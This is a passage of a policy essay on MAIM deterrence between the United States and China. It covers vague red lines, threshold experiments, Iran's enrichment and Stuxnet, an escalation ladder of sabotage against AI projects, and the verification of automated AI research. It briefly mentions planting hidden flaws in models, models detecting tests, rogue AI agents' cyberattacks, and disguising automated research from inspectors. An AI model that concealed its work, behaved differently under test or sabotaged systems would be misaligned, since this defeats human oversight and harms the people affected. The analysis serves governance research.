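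This works only if both the advance and the punishment come in small units. Someone advancing in small steps does best, in Schelling's phrase, when "retaliation comes only in the large economy size". Missile strikes come only in that size, but cyberattacks can be smaller, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want states to get better at disrupting AI projects by hacking. A gradual rise in danger is thus a stronger objection to a MAIM that relies on missiles than to one that begins with minor interference.

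### Vague lines

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, yet the American power grid has never been taken down by one.

The example supports them up to a point. The threat probably does add to a rival's caution, although it is hard to know why an attack has not happened, and a country at peace with the United States has little to gain from a blackout there. But smaller intrusions have continued. In February 2024, American agencies reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had gained access to the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies, apparently so that they could disrupt them in a future conflict. In some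 cases they had kept that access for at least five years. The vague threat that may have deterred a blackout did not deter these preparations, and an AI program that improves a little each month is more like the preparations.

Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that courts constrain people with terms nobody has defined exactly, such as "reasonable". Vague standards work in law, but there a judge decides disputed cases and the parties usually obey. When two governments disagree about whether a training run was reasonable, each decides its own case.

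Delaney's essay for IAPS gives the defenders another example. Nobody has said exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure NATO would never fire. But the border is clear in this case, and only the response is in doubt. American policy on Taiwan is similar, since everyone would recognize an invasion. With gradual AI progress, it is unclear which step crosses the line, so a rival could cross it without realizing.

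A vague line can still deter a rival, sometimes better than an exact one. Suppose the rival gains 1 from each step, and a strike would end its advance and inflict a loss of 30. The rival knows only that the line is somewhere from the sixth step to the fifteenth, with every position equally likely. The sixth step then carries a one-in-ten chance of a strike, or an expected loss of 3. That is more than the gain of 1, so the rival stops after five steps. If it had known the line was at the tenth step, it would have taken nine.

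If the rival would lose only 5 from a strike, its expected loss at the sixth step is 0.5, and it keeps going. The risk rises with each safe step because fewer positions remain, and after the tenth step the rival no longer gains by continuing. By then it has run a 50% risk of a strike.

A vague line therefore works better when the penalty for crossing it is severe. MAIM combines vague lines with mild first responses, which gives a rival good reason to keep probing. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that probing does little harm if the first response is mild and the rival learns from it where the line is. That is a fair reply as long as the rival draws the right lesson.

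Schelling suggests that a state that cannot define its commitments exactly might benefit from a reputation for occasionally overreacting. Salami tactics sometimes fail for this reason. Schelling thinks that the Soviet Union went too far in Cuba because it didn't realize that American patience was finite, and that the Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners expected Washington to tolerate. Both cases also show how misjudging a line can lead to war or close to it.

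### Talks and early warnings

A vague line can be a starting point for talks. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to keep discussing how they would respond to particular developments, and the defender who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests unofficial meetings of experts as well as official ones. Such talks are the defenders' best reply to the lack of a conspicuous point, because negotiators can choose a line that nobody would have guessed. They could also revise it as AI changes, which is harder with a line based only on precedent.

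Talks work less well when a government doesn't want to say exactly where its red line is. If the line is precise, the rival learns how far it can safely go, and explaining why the line is there may reveal what the government knows about the rival's laboratories. A government can also easily issue a warning and not act on it. As Delaney notes in the IAPS essay, China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so the United States might take the next one for a bluff.

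If verbal warnings fail, Hendrycks and Khoja expect early, mild sabotage to communicate the threat. Delaney agrees that it could, since China would begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, leaving time to negotiate. This resembles Schelling's advice to divide a threat into parts, so that the first few punishments make the later ones more believable.

Even if the rival knows who did the damage, the message is ambiguous. Suppose that China disrupts an American training run for two weeks. American officials might conclude that they had crossed a line and should go back, or that crossing it meant a two-week delay, which a company could add to its schedule. To rule out the second reading, China would have to show, through a believable threat or another attack, that its next response would be worse.

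### Experiments with a hidden threshold

The climate economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg have tested how people behave when they know that crossing a threshold will bring catastrophe but don't know exactly where the threshold is. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) describes their experiment with 400 students in Germany, divided into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips for 10 cents each and another ten for €1 each. Every chip paid each member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost a large sum, typically €15. The students first announced a non-binding target for the group and a non-binding pledge for themselves, then chose how much to contribute.

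In one version, the students knew that the group needed 150 chips. In another, they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, and a computerized spinning wheel picked the number after they had contributed. In two more versions, the size of the loss was also uncertain, ranging from €10 to €20.

| Chips needed | Loss per student | Groups that avoided the loss | Average number of chips bought |
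|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Of the 20 groups with a hidden threshold, 16 bought so few chips that they had no chance of avoiding the loss. The other four had chances of 7% to 20%, and all four lost when the wheel was spun. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

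The payoffs explain why. If the threshold is 150 and everyone else is buying 15 chips, a student who buys one fewer saves €1 and loses €15. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* concludes more generally that an agreement of this kind needs no outside enforcement, because the catastrophe is penalty enough. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the buyer, or 20 cents with the ordinary payment, but the chip costs €1. Each chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so each student would like the others to buy them.

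Talking didn't solve this problem. Groups with a hidden threshold announced higher targets than the others, 166 or 167 chips on average, but then bought only about half that many. Between 75% and 82% of their members gave less than they had pledged, compared with 2% when the threshold was known.

A threshold does not have to be known exactly, though. For the stakes in this experiment, a €1 chip is worth contributing if the uncertain range is no wider than about 16 chips, for example from 142 to 158. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the prediction that cooperation succeeds when the range is narrower than such a dividing line and fails when it is wider, and they found strong support for it. Another paper on these experiments, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous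 climate change*, notes that people still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

Estimates of when AI would escape control are far less precise than a range of 142 to 158. If the United States and China behaved like the students, they would agree that the danger was serious, promise restraint and then each do too little. The finding about the size of the loss is more encouraging, because it suggests that the two governments would not have to agree on how bad a loss of control would be, as long as both thought it bad enough. But even the smallest loss in the experiment was larger than the cost of avoiding it, so the finding is little evidence of how a government would act if it thought the danger might be imaginary.

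Two states could do better than ten students, because governments can watch each other for years, respond to cheating and build trust slowly. The students made one decision and only afterwards saw what the others had paid.

They could also do much worse, because the students had no wish to harm each other and a catastrophe hurt them all equally. Losing control of AI would resemble that, but a strategic monopoly would benefit the state that gained it and be disastrous for the other. If both governments knew exactly where such a monopoly began, the leading state might try to reach that point.

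The natural threshold in the experiments was hidden, but people can choose where to draw a red line and announce it. If China believably threatened to disrupt any American project above a certain level, an American company near that level would be like a student who knew that the number was 150. The level could be well below the real danger, wherever that was. A red line therefore does not need a sharp danger threshold, but it does need a quantity that both sides can measure and a threat that the rival believes.

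### Iran's uranium

Governments have drawn lines on a gradual scale before. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear development, and enriching uranium is a gradual process. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons, with no abrupt physical change in the uranium along the way.

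Enrichment percentages are a poor guide to how close a country is to a bomb, because the early stages take most of the work. The figures below come from the standard enrichment formula and assume that the plant's waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235.

| Purity | Share of the work of reaching 90% already done |
|---|---|
| 3.67% | about 60% |
| 20% | about 90% |
| 60% | over 97% |

Once uranium is enriched to 60%, very little work remains to reach weapons grade, so a red line there is less cautious than it may look. Automated AI research poses a similar problem, because by Amdahl's law much of the speed-up can come from automating the last few percent of the work.

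Officials therefore came to rely on breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. This single figure combines the purity of the uranium, the size of the stockpile and the number of centrifuges. It also measures how long a state considering an attack has left to act, which is what that state most needs to know.

In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. The line meant that Iran must not enrich enough uranium to 20% for a first weapon, an amount analysts put at about 240 kilograms. Iran stayed below that amount, partly by turning some of its 20% uranium into material for reactor fuel. It may have done so because of the threat, sanctions or its desire for a deal. Meanwhile it increased its installed centrifuges from about 11,000 to about 19,000,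 which would have let it enrich faster later.

Iran's broader 2015 agreement with six major powers limited uranium purity to 3.67%, the stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms and the number of centrifuges enriching it to about 5,000. Iran also accepted extensive inspections. The limits together lengthened the breakout time from two or three months to about a year. Nobody would have arrived at 3.67% by guessing what the other side had in mind, so the agreement bears out Schelling's point that negotiators can use arbitrary numbers. Inspectors found that Iran kept to the main limits until after the United States withdrew in 2018.

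Iran then raised its enrichment level in steps, passing 3.67% in July 2019, starting enrichment to 20% in January 2021 and reaching 60% that April. None of these steps led to war, but the last two followed attacks that Iran blamed on Israel. Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20% days after assassins killed the country's leading nuclear scientist, and Iran announced the move to 60% two days after sabotage at its Natanz plant. If the attacks were warnings, Iran responded by enriching further, which counts against the hope that a rival will learn from early sabotage where to stop.

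By 2024 American officials put the breakout time at one or two weeks. On June 13, 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and many other targets, and on June 22 the United States bombed three of the nuclear sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitored the program, estimated that Iran then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

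Slicing did not protect Iran indefinitely, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja. The accumulated steps eventually mattered, as they do in the example with a strike that costs 5. But Iran had been enriching to 60% for four years and had not reached a new level of purity just before the attack. Israel said that Iran was moving toward a weapon, while the American intelligence chief had told Congress in March that it was not building one. An attack had also become easier, because Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defenses and its ally Hezbollah in 2024, and an American deadline for negotiations had just passed. A rival that watches only its own progress cannot foresee an attack prompted by such changes.

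The threats had mixed results as a deterrent. They did not stop Iran from enriching uranium to 60% or prevent a war, though they may have helped keep it from building a bomb. The attack made the program harder to monitor. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, and by November inspectors still could not verify what had happened to the 60% uranium.

Iran was in some ways an easy case. For years, inspectors could weigh its uranium and count its centrifuges. Breakout time also has a definite end point, roughly 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, whereas nobody knows how much AI capability would give a state a strategic monopoly. And Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Attacking a nuclear power would be far more dangerous, so a government might let many more steps pass before it acted.

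## The escalation ladder and what sabotage achieves

A government that thinks its rival's AI program has gone too far has to choose how to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the choices as an escalation ladder, from espionage through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and strikes on data centers to wider hostilities. The idea comes from Cold War strategy. In 1965 the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published a 44-rung ladder from diplomatic quarrel to all-out nuclear war.

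An escalation ladder gives the target several chances to back down. David Abecassis of MIRI adds that it helps an attacker who doesn't know what will work. A government that has never sabotaged a large AI project can only guess how much damage a mild attack would do, so it may have to try one before it can tell whether it needs a severe one.

### From spying to war

Espionage comes first because a saboteur has to know what to disrupt. It carries little risk of provoking a war, since governments spy on each other all the time and rarely treat it as a reason for one. For the same reason, the target learns almost nothing from it about where a red line might be. Watching a project doesn't delay it, but stealing from it can have a similar effect to a delay. A defender of the proposal, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, says stealing a model's weights is arguably a maiming attack,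 because it narrows the gap between the two states. A country six months behind could catch up overnight, although Delaney notes that China might lack the chips to make full use of a stolen model. Theft doesn't reduce the risk of losing control of a dangerous model, and it gives a second state a copy.

Covert sabotage means using insiders or hackers to interfere with a project so that the AI turns out worse than it should. The attacker risks discovery, and would then probably lose its access. The delay depends on how soon the developer finds the sabotage. Abecassis points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to the last good copy. A fault they catch after two weeks sets them back about two weeks, plus the time it takes to find the cause. If nobody notices until a four-month training run is over, they could lose four months or more.

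Sabotage could also make a country doubt AI that works well. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim that it had. The United States might then hesitate to trust its own AI with military tasks, which would limit its advantage without delaying the research.

An overt cyberattack, for example on a data center's power or cooling, makes it clear that somebody objects, but it also gives the victim a reason to retaliate. Operators who only have to restart their machines may lose a few days, while damage to equipment that is hard to replace could delay them by months. Abecassis doubts that such an attack would reach most of a country's AI hardware, because different organizations run it and the machines vary. Operators could also cut the power before the damage spread.

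The next rung is striking data centers with missiles or drones. Hendrycks and colleagues include these physical, or "kinetic", attacks but call them "likely unnecessary". Such a strike would send an unmistakable signal, but it might start a war. Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was in open conflict with the United States at the time, and neither host country has nuclear weapons. A peacetime strike on American or Chinese soil would be a far larger step.

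Suppose a country's AI computing capacity doubles every year, and chip factories keep delivering new chips on schedule after a strike. If the strike destroys a share *x* of that capacity, the country needs log₂(1 + *x*) years to regain its original capacity.

| Share of computing capacity destroyed | Time to regain it |
|---|---|
| 11% | 1.8 months |
| 30% | 4.5 months |
| 50% | 7 months |
| 90% | 11 months |
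| 100% | 12 months |

Even total destruction would set a country back only a year, because in an industry that doubles annually, next year's deliveries equal everything installed so far. Real recovery would probably take longer, since new chips need buildings and electricity, and the attacker could strike again. The attacker could also cut off the supply of chips, which Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could do for months or years, and recovery would then hardly begin. But a country that lost half its capacity could give its most important project priority on the rest, and Wildeford and Delaney note that developers can move training to other sites.

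Wider hostilities are the last resort. The attacker would threaten or hit targets unrelated to AI, moving from denial to punishment. This would signal to its rival that it would rather fight than fall behind. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions ends with high-altitude nuclear explosions over the United States, which would wreck electronics across the country and might set its AI back by years, but would also give both governments much more urgent problems than American AI.

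### What Stuxnet achieved

Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. Press reports attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted to it.

The physical damage was modest. Abecassis says the worm probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. That fits an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the start of 2010.

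Estimates of the delay vary more. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years. Other experts were skeptical because enrichment had recovered. Iran produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. Both views could be right if Iran would have expanded even faster without the worm, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

A delay of 18 months would matter more in AI. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. If China delayed American AI by longer than the American lead, and its own program went unharmed, it would take the lead. But Stuxnet doesn't show that an attack on AI would cause a delay that long. By the calculation above, a country that lost 11% of its computing capacity would recover in less than two months. A developer can also restore a damaged model from a saved copy,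 whereas Iran had to replace its broken centrifuges.

Iran also learned from the Stuxnet attack. After a security company in Belarus found the worm in June 2010, Iran knew what to look for, and over the next few years it installed thousands more centrifuges. A method of cyberattack usually works best the first time, so anyone who expects to need it again can't count on it working as well.

### Warnings that look like accidents

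According to the Times, the people behind Stuxnet wanted the Iranians to blame their own mistakes. The worm showed operators normal readings while the machines were failing. Engineers suspected bad parts, and Iran dismissed some of its staff. Hiding the cause helped the sabotage but made it useless as a warning, because engineers who suspect a bad part will replace it, not advise the government to stop enriching uranium.

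Sabotage is at least as easy to hide in an AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the results of a training run are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, so a developer may not recognize an attack. If 10 out of 100 large training runs fail by accident and 2 fail because of sabotage, a developer whose run fails should think an accident five times as likely as sabotage. It would look for a bug, start again and learn nothing about any red line.

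If the failures continue, accidents become an unlikely explanation. With a 10% accident rate, the chance of five accidental failures in a row is one in 100,000. So sabotage frequent enough to hold a project back can't stay hidden for long. But even a developer who is certain of sabotage may not know who is responsible or what they want. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who was behind it. As AI agents become more capable, the victim of an attack will have to consider the possibility that no government ordered it.

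Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence works without attribution. This is reasonable if the developer knows which activities lead to the failures. If every large project suffers failures, whether or not it involves an intelligence recursion, the developer has no reason to give up the recursion in particular.

The saboteur could instead tell the rival government privately what it had done and why. Both governments could then avoid public pressure to escalate. But the saboteur would also be confessing to an attack, and probably helping the rival find and fix the vulnerability.

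Open signals can fail too. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door simulation of a US-China crisis in which the American team thought it was signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. The simulation didn't concern AI, but MAIM would rely on the same two governments to read each other's signals. A rival might mistake a deliberately mild cyberattack for the start of a larger one.

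### One climb or constant friction

If AI becomes dangerous at a particular threshold, a state needs the escalation ladder only when a rival approaches that threshold. It can keep its best means of attack in reserve, warn the rival, and escalate if the warning fails. It also knows which project it has to stop.

A short delay could matter a great deal at that moment. In the earlier example of two countries that start recursions six months apart, the leader makes five years of progress while the other makes half a year's. If sabotage delayed the leader by six months, both would start together and neither would gain that advantage. The attacker would still have to be ready to sabotage the leader again, since the leader could rebuild, but each attempt would be a separate event.

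If the danger rises gradually, there is no such event. The attacker has to choose a response that fits the current danger, observe its effect, and repeat the process as the danger grows. An attacker that sets a developer back one month in every three slows it by a third, so two years of work takes three years. To stop the developer altogether, each attack would have to undo all the developer's progress since the last one.

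Accelerating research makes this harder. If research becomes twice as fast, an attacker has to take away half of the developer's working time to bring it back to its old pace, and if it becomes ten times as fast, nine tenths. Sabotage that seemed severe at first would gradually become an inconvenience, and the attacker would have to escalate or let its rival pull ahead.

Tabletop exercises offer some evidence of what sabotage might achieve. Abecassis has taken part in exercises where people play governments and companies in an imagined AI race, including one based on *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid progress toward superintelligence. The American and Chinese sides commonly used covert sabotage against each other, and AI development continued at a slower pace. Abecassis had yet to see espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stop it in a game.

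Abecassis acknowledges that the sample is small. The outcome of such exercises also depends on the organizers' assumptions about sabotage, such as how quickly developers can recover from it. The exercises are therefore better evidence about what people will try than about what sabotage would achieve. Players in both roles apparently found sabotage tempting, and neither side gave up its project because of it.

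RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) offers some theoretical support for this. It models the race between the United States and China, beginning with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, but both would do better if they cooperated. Suppose each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each country gains 1 by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and get 1 instead of 3. Root likewise finds that cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but that the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

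Players who repeat a prisoner's dilemma many times can sometimes learn to cooperate, because each can punish the other's betrayals in the next round. But in Root's model, repetition made the rivalry worse, as did the prospect of "wonder weapons" and of preemptive strikes. A country that expects a breakthrough to settle the contest has less reason to fear punishment afterwards.

MAIM could succeed even if sabotage were constant, because it is meant to preserve a balance of power, which doesn't require progress to stop. Suppose the leading country would advance four steps a year and its rival three. If the rival's sabotage delays the leader by three months each year, both advance three steps and the gap stays the same. The leader's government might find that maddening, but neither country would gain a monopoly.

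In the games, however, both sides sabotaged each other. If each loses three months a year, the leader advances 3 steps and its rival 2.25, so the gap still widens, but more slowly. Everyone would have more time to learn how to keep AI under control, but they might well spend it on repairs and secrecy instead. A developer that has just lost three months will also be tempted to make up the time by skipping safety tests.

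Frequent small attacks also add up to a considerable risk of war. Suppose a cyberattack delays a rival by two months and carries a 1% chance of starting a war, while a missile strike delays it by a year and carries a 20% chance. Six cyberattacks would cause the same one-year delay with a total risk of about 6%. Delaying the rival by five years would take 30 cyberattacks, with a total risk of about 26%, or five annual missile strikes, with a total risk of about 67%. With a danger threshold, the attacker might have to risk an attack only once or twice.

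Routine attacks also lose their value as warnings. If China disrupted an American laboratory every few months, American officials would see the next disruption as more of the usual harassment, even if China meant it as a final warning. Mild punishments can follow small advances closely, as Schelling recommended, but a state that relies on them will need another way to show that a particular advance is intolerable.

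### Whether the threat is believable

The saboteur's fear of retaliation makes the threat less believable, as Wildeford and Delaney argue. Delaney adds that data centers serve the rest of the economy and the armed forces. An attack meant to delay one AI project might look like an attempt to cripple the country.

Michael Mazarr and two RAND colleagues also argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Whether an attacker would need to hit that many depends on what it is trying to stop. A recursion involving thousands of AIs might run in a handful of data centers, and the proposal's defenders are right that frontier data centers are few. If the danger comes from the gradual progress of a whole industry, the attacker would have to damage most of that industry or settle for slowing it down. Mazarr's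 objection that there would be too many targets is consistent with his expectation of gradual progress, but it has less force against a threat to stop a recursion.

The same is true of a government's will to attack. In a study quoted by the newsletter Import AI, RAND researchers found that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect artificial general intelligence to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country to keep its lead. Leaders who expect slow change and a short-lived lead have less to fear, so their threats to attack are less believable.

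Governments might also hesitate to carry out sabotage that other countries would condemn. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the bid for dominance better, and that a state defending itself against such a bid can justify sabotage. They have a point if a bid is under way. But the attacker would have to persuade its allies and its own officials that it is, and a company that improves its models a little every month looks like it is only competing for customers.

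Abecassis thinks the ladder itself may help, because a government that has carried out a mild attack has shown some determination, and its rival will take the next threat more seriously. This is probably the best argument for having lower rungs, though it works only if the rival knows who carried out the attack.

### The cost of being stopped

Even a rival that believes the threat may carry on if, as Rehman and colleagues objected, stopping would be about as bad for it as being sabotaged. The two outcomes are closest on the lower rungs of the ladder. A developer whose training run fails has lost the run and some money, so it might as well have tried. A missile strike also destroys buildings and chips that the country could have used for ordinary AI, and it may kill people, so stopping voluntarily is clearly the better choice. This is a problem for MAIM because a rival has the least reason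 to fear the attacks it would find most believable.

The attacker can make stopping more attractive by offering something in return. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also limit its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. By stopping voluntarily, the United States would gain Chinese restraint, which it would not get by racing until China attacked. Rehman and colleagues' comparison leaves out such bargains. But the offer has to be genuine. Delaney thinks that if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate.

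Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is useful even against a determined rival. They hope to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to arrangements that they can verify better. A delay is therefore valuable in itself, and the threat can cause one even if nobody carries it out. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a data center deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. If an ordinary one takes a year, a developer that went underground out of fear would lose two to four years, which is longer than the delay from the missile strike in the earlier calculation.

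Instead of building underground, a developer could spread its work over more sites, or build quickly above ground and hope to finish before anyone dared to attack. Either option would still burden the developer, but much less than digging would.

Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a rival's defiance to reveal its intentions. How much other states would learn depends on what a peaceful country would do in the same position. Peaceful governments may also harden their data centers to make themselves less vulnerable, and Frelinger and Mueller recommend a more resilient AI industry as a way to avoid war. Suppose 90% of aggressive governments and 60% of peaceful ones would harden their data centers under threat. Seeing a rival do so would raise another state's estimate that the rival is aggressive from 50% to only 60%. Refusing inspections while ignoring warnings would be stronger evidence, because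 fewer peaceful governments would do both.

Sabotage and the fear of it could therefore make a race slower and more expensive, even if AI advanced gradually. They are much less likely to make a government that wants superintelligence give up, unless the attacker is willing to escalate far or can offer something in return.

### Delaney's estimates

In the IAPS essay, Delaney divided the whole argument into three questions, taking the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur. He estimated the probability of a yes to each question, assuming that the earlier answers were yes.

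He gave a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. If China does expect this, he gave a 60% chance that it will attack American AI and delay it by at least six months. If that happens, he gave a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war.

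Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The same numbers also give the chances of the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to, but does not delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China delays American AI by six months or more, and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China delays American AI by six months or more, and the United States backs down | 25% |

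Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that these pressures will slow AI by at least six months, but his definitions imply a higher figure. The second question already includes a delay of that length, so the chance of one is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is better understood as the chance that China attacks and the United States gives up on developing superintelligence alone. For anyone worried about war, the most important number in the table may be the other 17%, which is the chance that China attacks, American AI falls at least six months behind schedule, and the United States carries on or hits back.

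The method can also miss successful deterrence. If the United States slowed down because it expected Chinese attacks, MAIM would have worked, but the answer to the second question would be no because China never attacked. Delaney recognizes that the United States might decide not to race, at least not visibly, if it foresaw all this. Some of the 28% could therefore reflect successful deterrence.

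The figures are one informed person's judgments. Raising each by ten percentage points brings the result to 39%, and lowering each by ten brings it to 15%. The figures also depend on how quickly AI advances. Delaney thinks a very fast takeoff could take China by surprise, and a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. He thinks a takeoff of months to years is most likely to give China both a reason to attack and the time to do it. Even then, he thinks China might not attack, partly because there is no clear red line.

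## Verification of a threshold and of a gradual rise

A red line is of little use to a government that can't tell whether its rival has crossed it. If danger arrives at a threshold, inspectors or spies only have to determine whether a project is running AI research without people. If danger rises gradually, they have to measure how far automation has gone and how fast it is advancing, and both governments have to accept the scale they use.

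Whether a laboratory has crossed a threshold can depend on whether a few human reviewers still influence its research. Measuring the speed of research is less sensitive to that, but measurement error can hide a gradual rise. Suppose inspectors estimate a laboratory's research speed every quarter with a typical error of 10%, while the true speed rises by 10% a quarter. The difference between two estimates has a typical error of about 14%, so after one quarter the inspectors can't tell whether research has sped up. After a year the speed has risen by 46%, about three times the likely error, and they can be fairly sure. If their method always errs by the same proportion, the errors cancel when they compare estimates, so they can work out how fast research is accelerating even if they don't know its actual speed.

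Each government would also prefer a scale on which its own projects look harmless. A country with efficient software and few chips would want to count chips, while a country with many chips, most of them serving customers, would rather measure the share of its research done by AI.

### What outsiders can see

Chips are the easiest part of an AI project to track because only a few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's figures to show how much investigators can learn from public information. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalog of large data centers accounts for only 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which is also a rough upper limit on the size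 of the largest hidden cluster.

Observers recognize data centers from above mainly by their cooling equipment, and small data centers look like ordinary buildings. The table gives sizes in H100s, Nvidia chips that analysts use as a unit of computing capacity.

| Capacity | Power | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of that size |
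| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that searches satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Owners can hide larger sites if they try, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a hidden data center with the capacity of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. Electricity records help only somewhat, because cryptocurrency mines and smelters also draw a large, steady load.

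A site near the limit of detection might be big enough for an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks's example of a red line was thousands of AIs doing research. If each AI needed two H100s, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could run 5,000 AIs. That would leave no chips for experiments, so a real project of that size would have to run fewer AIs and would probably advance more slowly than a leading company.

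People are another source of information. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI development, and ranks whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering among the best ways to find a secret project. But these sources become less useful as AI takes over the work, because a laboratory that has replaced its researchers has fewer people who might defect or talk. A spy agency may therefore learn the least about a project when it reaches full automation.

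Outsiders can also test published models. If one improved more than its developer's known chips and methods could explain, that would justify a closer look but would not prove much, because nobody can reliably predict what a given amount of computing power will produce, and models are increasingly able to detect tests. A developer can also leave its best model unpublished.

New algorithms are much harder to observe. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the capacity of fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers have to test promising ideas on more chips, which gives a rival a better chance of noticing.

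A company's use of its own models may be the hardest thing for outsiders to see. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that companies use new systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research before anyone outside knew. Laws that require AI companies to report on their work either cover this use poorly or don't specify which figures to report. Outsiders learn about it largely from voluntary disclosures, such as Anthropic's statement that AI completed 26% of the company's research work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

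### Why automated research looks like ordinary service

Inference means running a trained model, as opposed to training, which creates or changes the model. A company's chips perform inference when a customer asks its chatbot a question, and also when an AI agent works out how to improve the next model and writes the code. An agent that repairs a bank's software and an agent that rewrites a developer's training code could be two copies of the same model running in the same building.

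Automated research also requires experiments and, occasionally, a large training run to produce the next model. The large run is visible, but every leading developer does these, whether or not its research is automated. The experiments are small enough to go unnoticed among a big data center's other work.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, of which 80,000 serve customers, 15,000 train a new model and 5,000 run experiments. If it moved half of the chips that serve customers over to its own research agents, it would greatly increase its AI workforce, but the number of chips running inference would still be 80,000. Network traffic might reveal the change, because answers to customers leave the building while research agents' work mostly stays inside, but the company could disguise its traffic.

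*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that developers increasingly improve results by letting a model compute for longer during inference, when it answers, and that training and inference may come to look more alike. A rule that covers only training would then miss a growing share of what makes AI powerful.

### Arnold's four problems

In the AI Frontiers essay, Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons why states may misjudge each other's progress. One is that they may watch the wrong things. The 2025 proposal emphasizes computing power, chips and data centers, but a country can also advance through better algorithms, new model architectures or more efficient use of data. Arnold cites DeepSeek-R1, whose developers needed relatively little infrastructure and partly credited the design of their algorithms. A government that judged China by its chips would have underestimated its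 progress. Arnold also quotes a commentary that saw American officials' surprise as a sign that intelligence agencies had not warned them properly.

DeepSeek released R1 openly, so other countries could study it within days. If a state kept such a model secret, its rivals would have only a misleading chip count by which to judge its AI progress.

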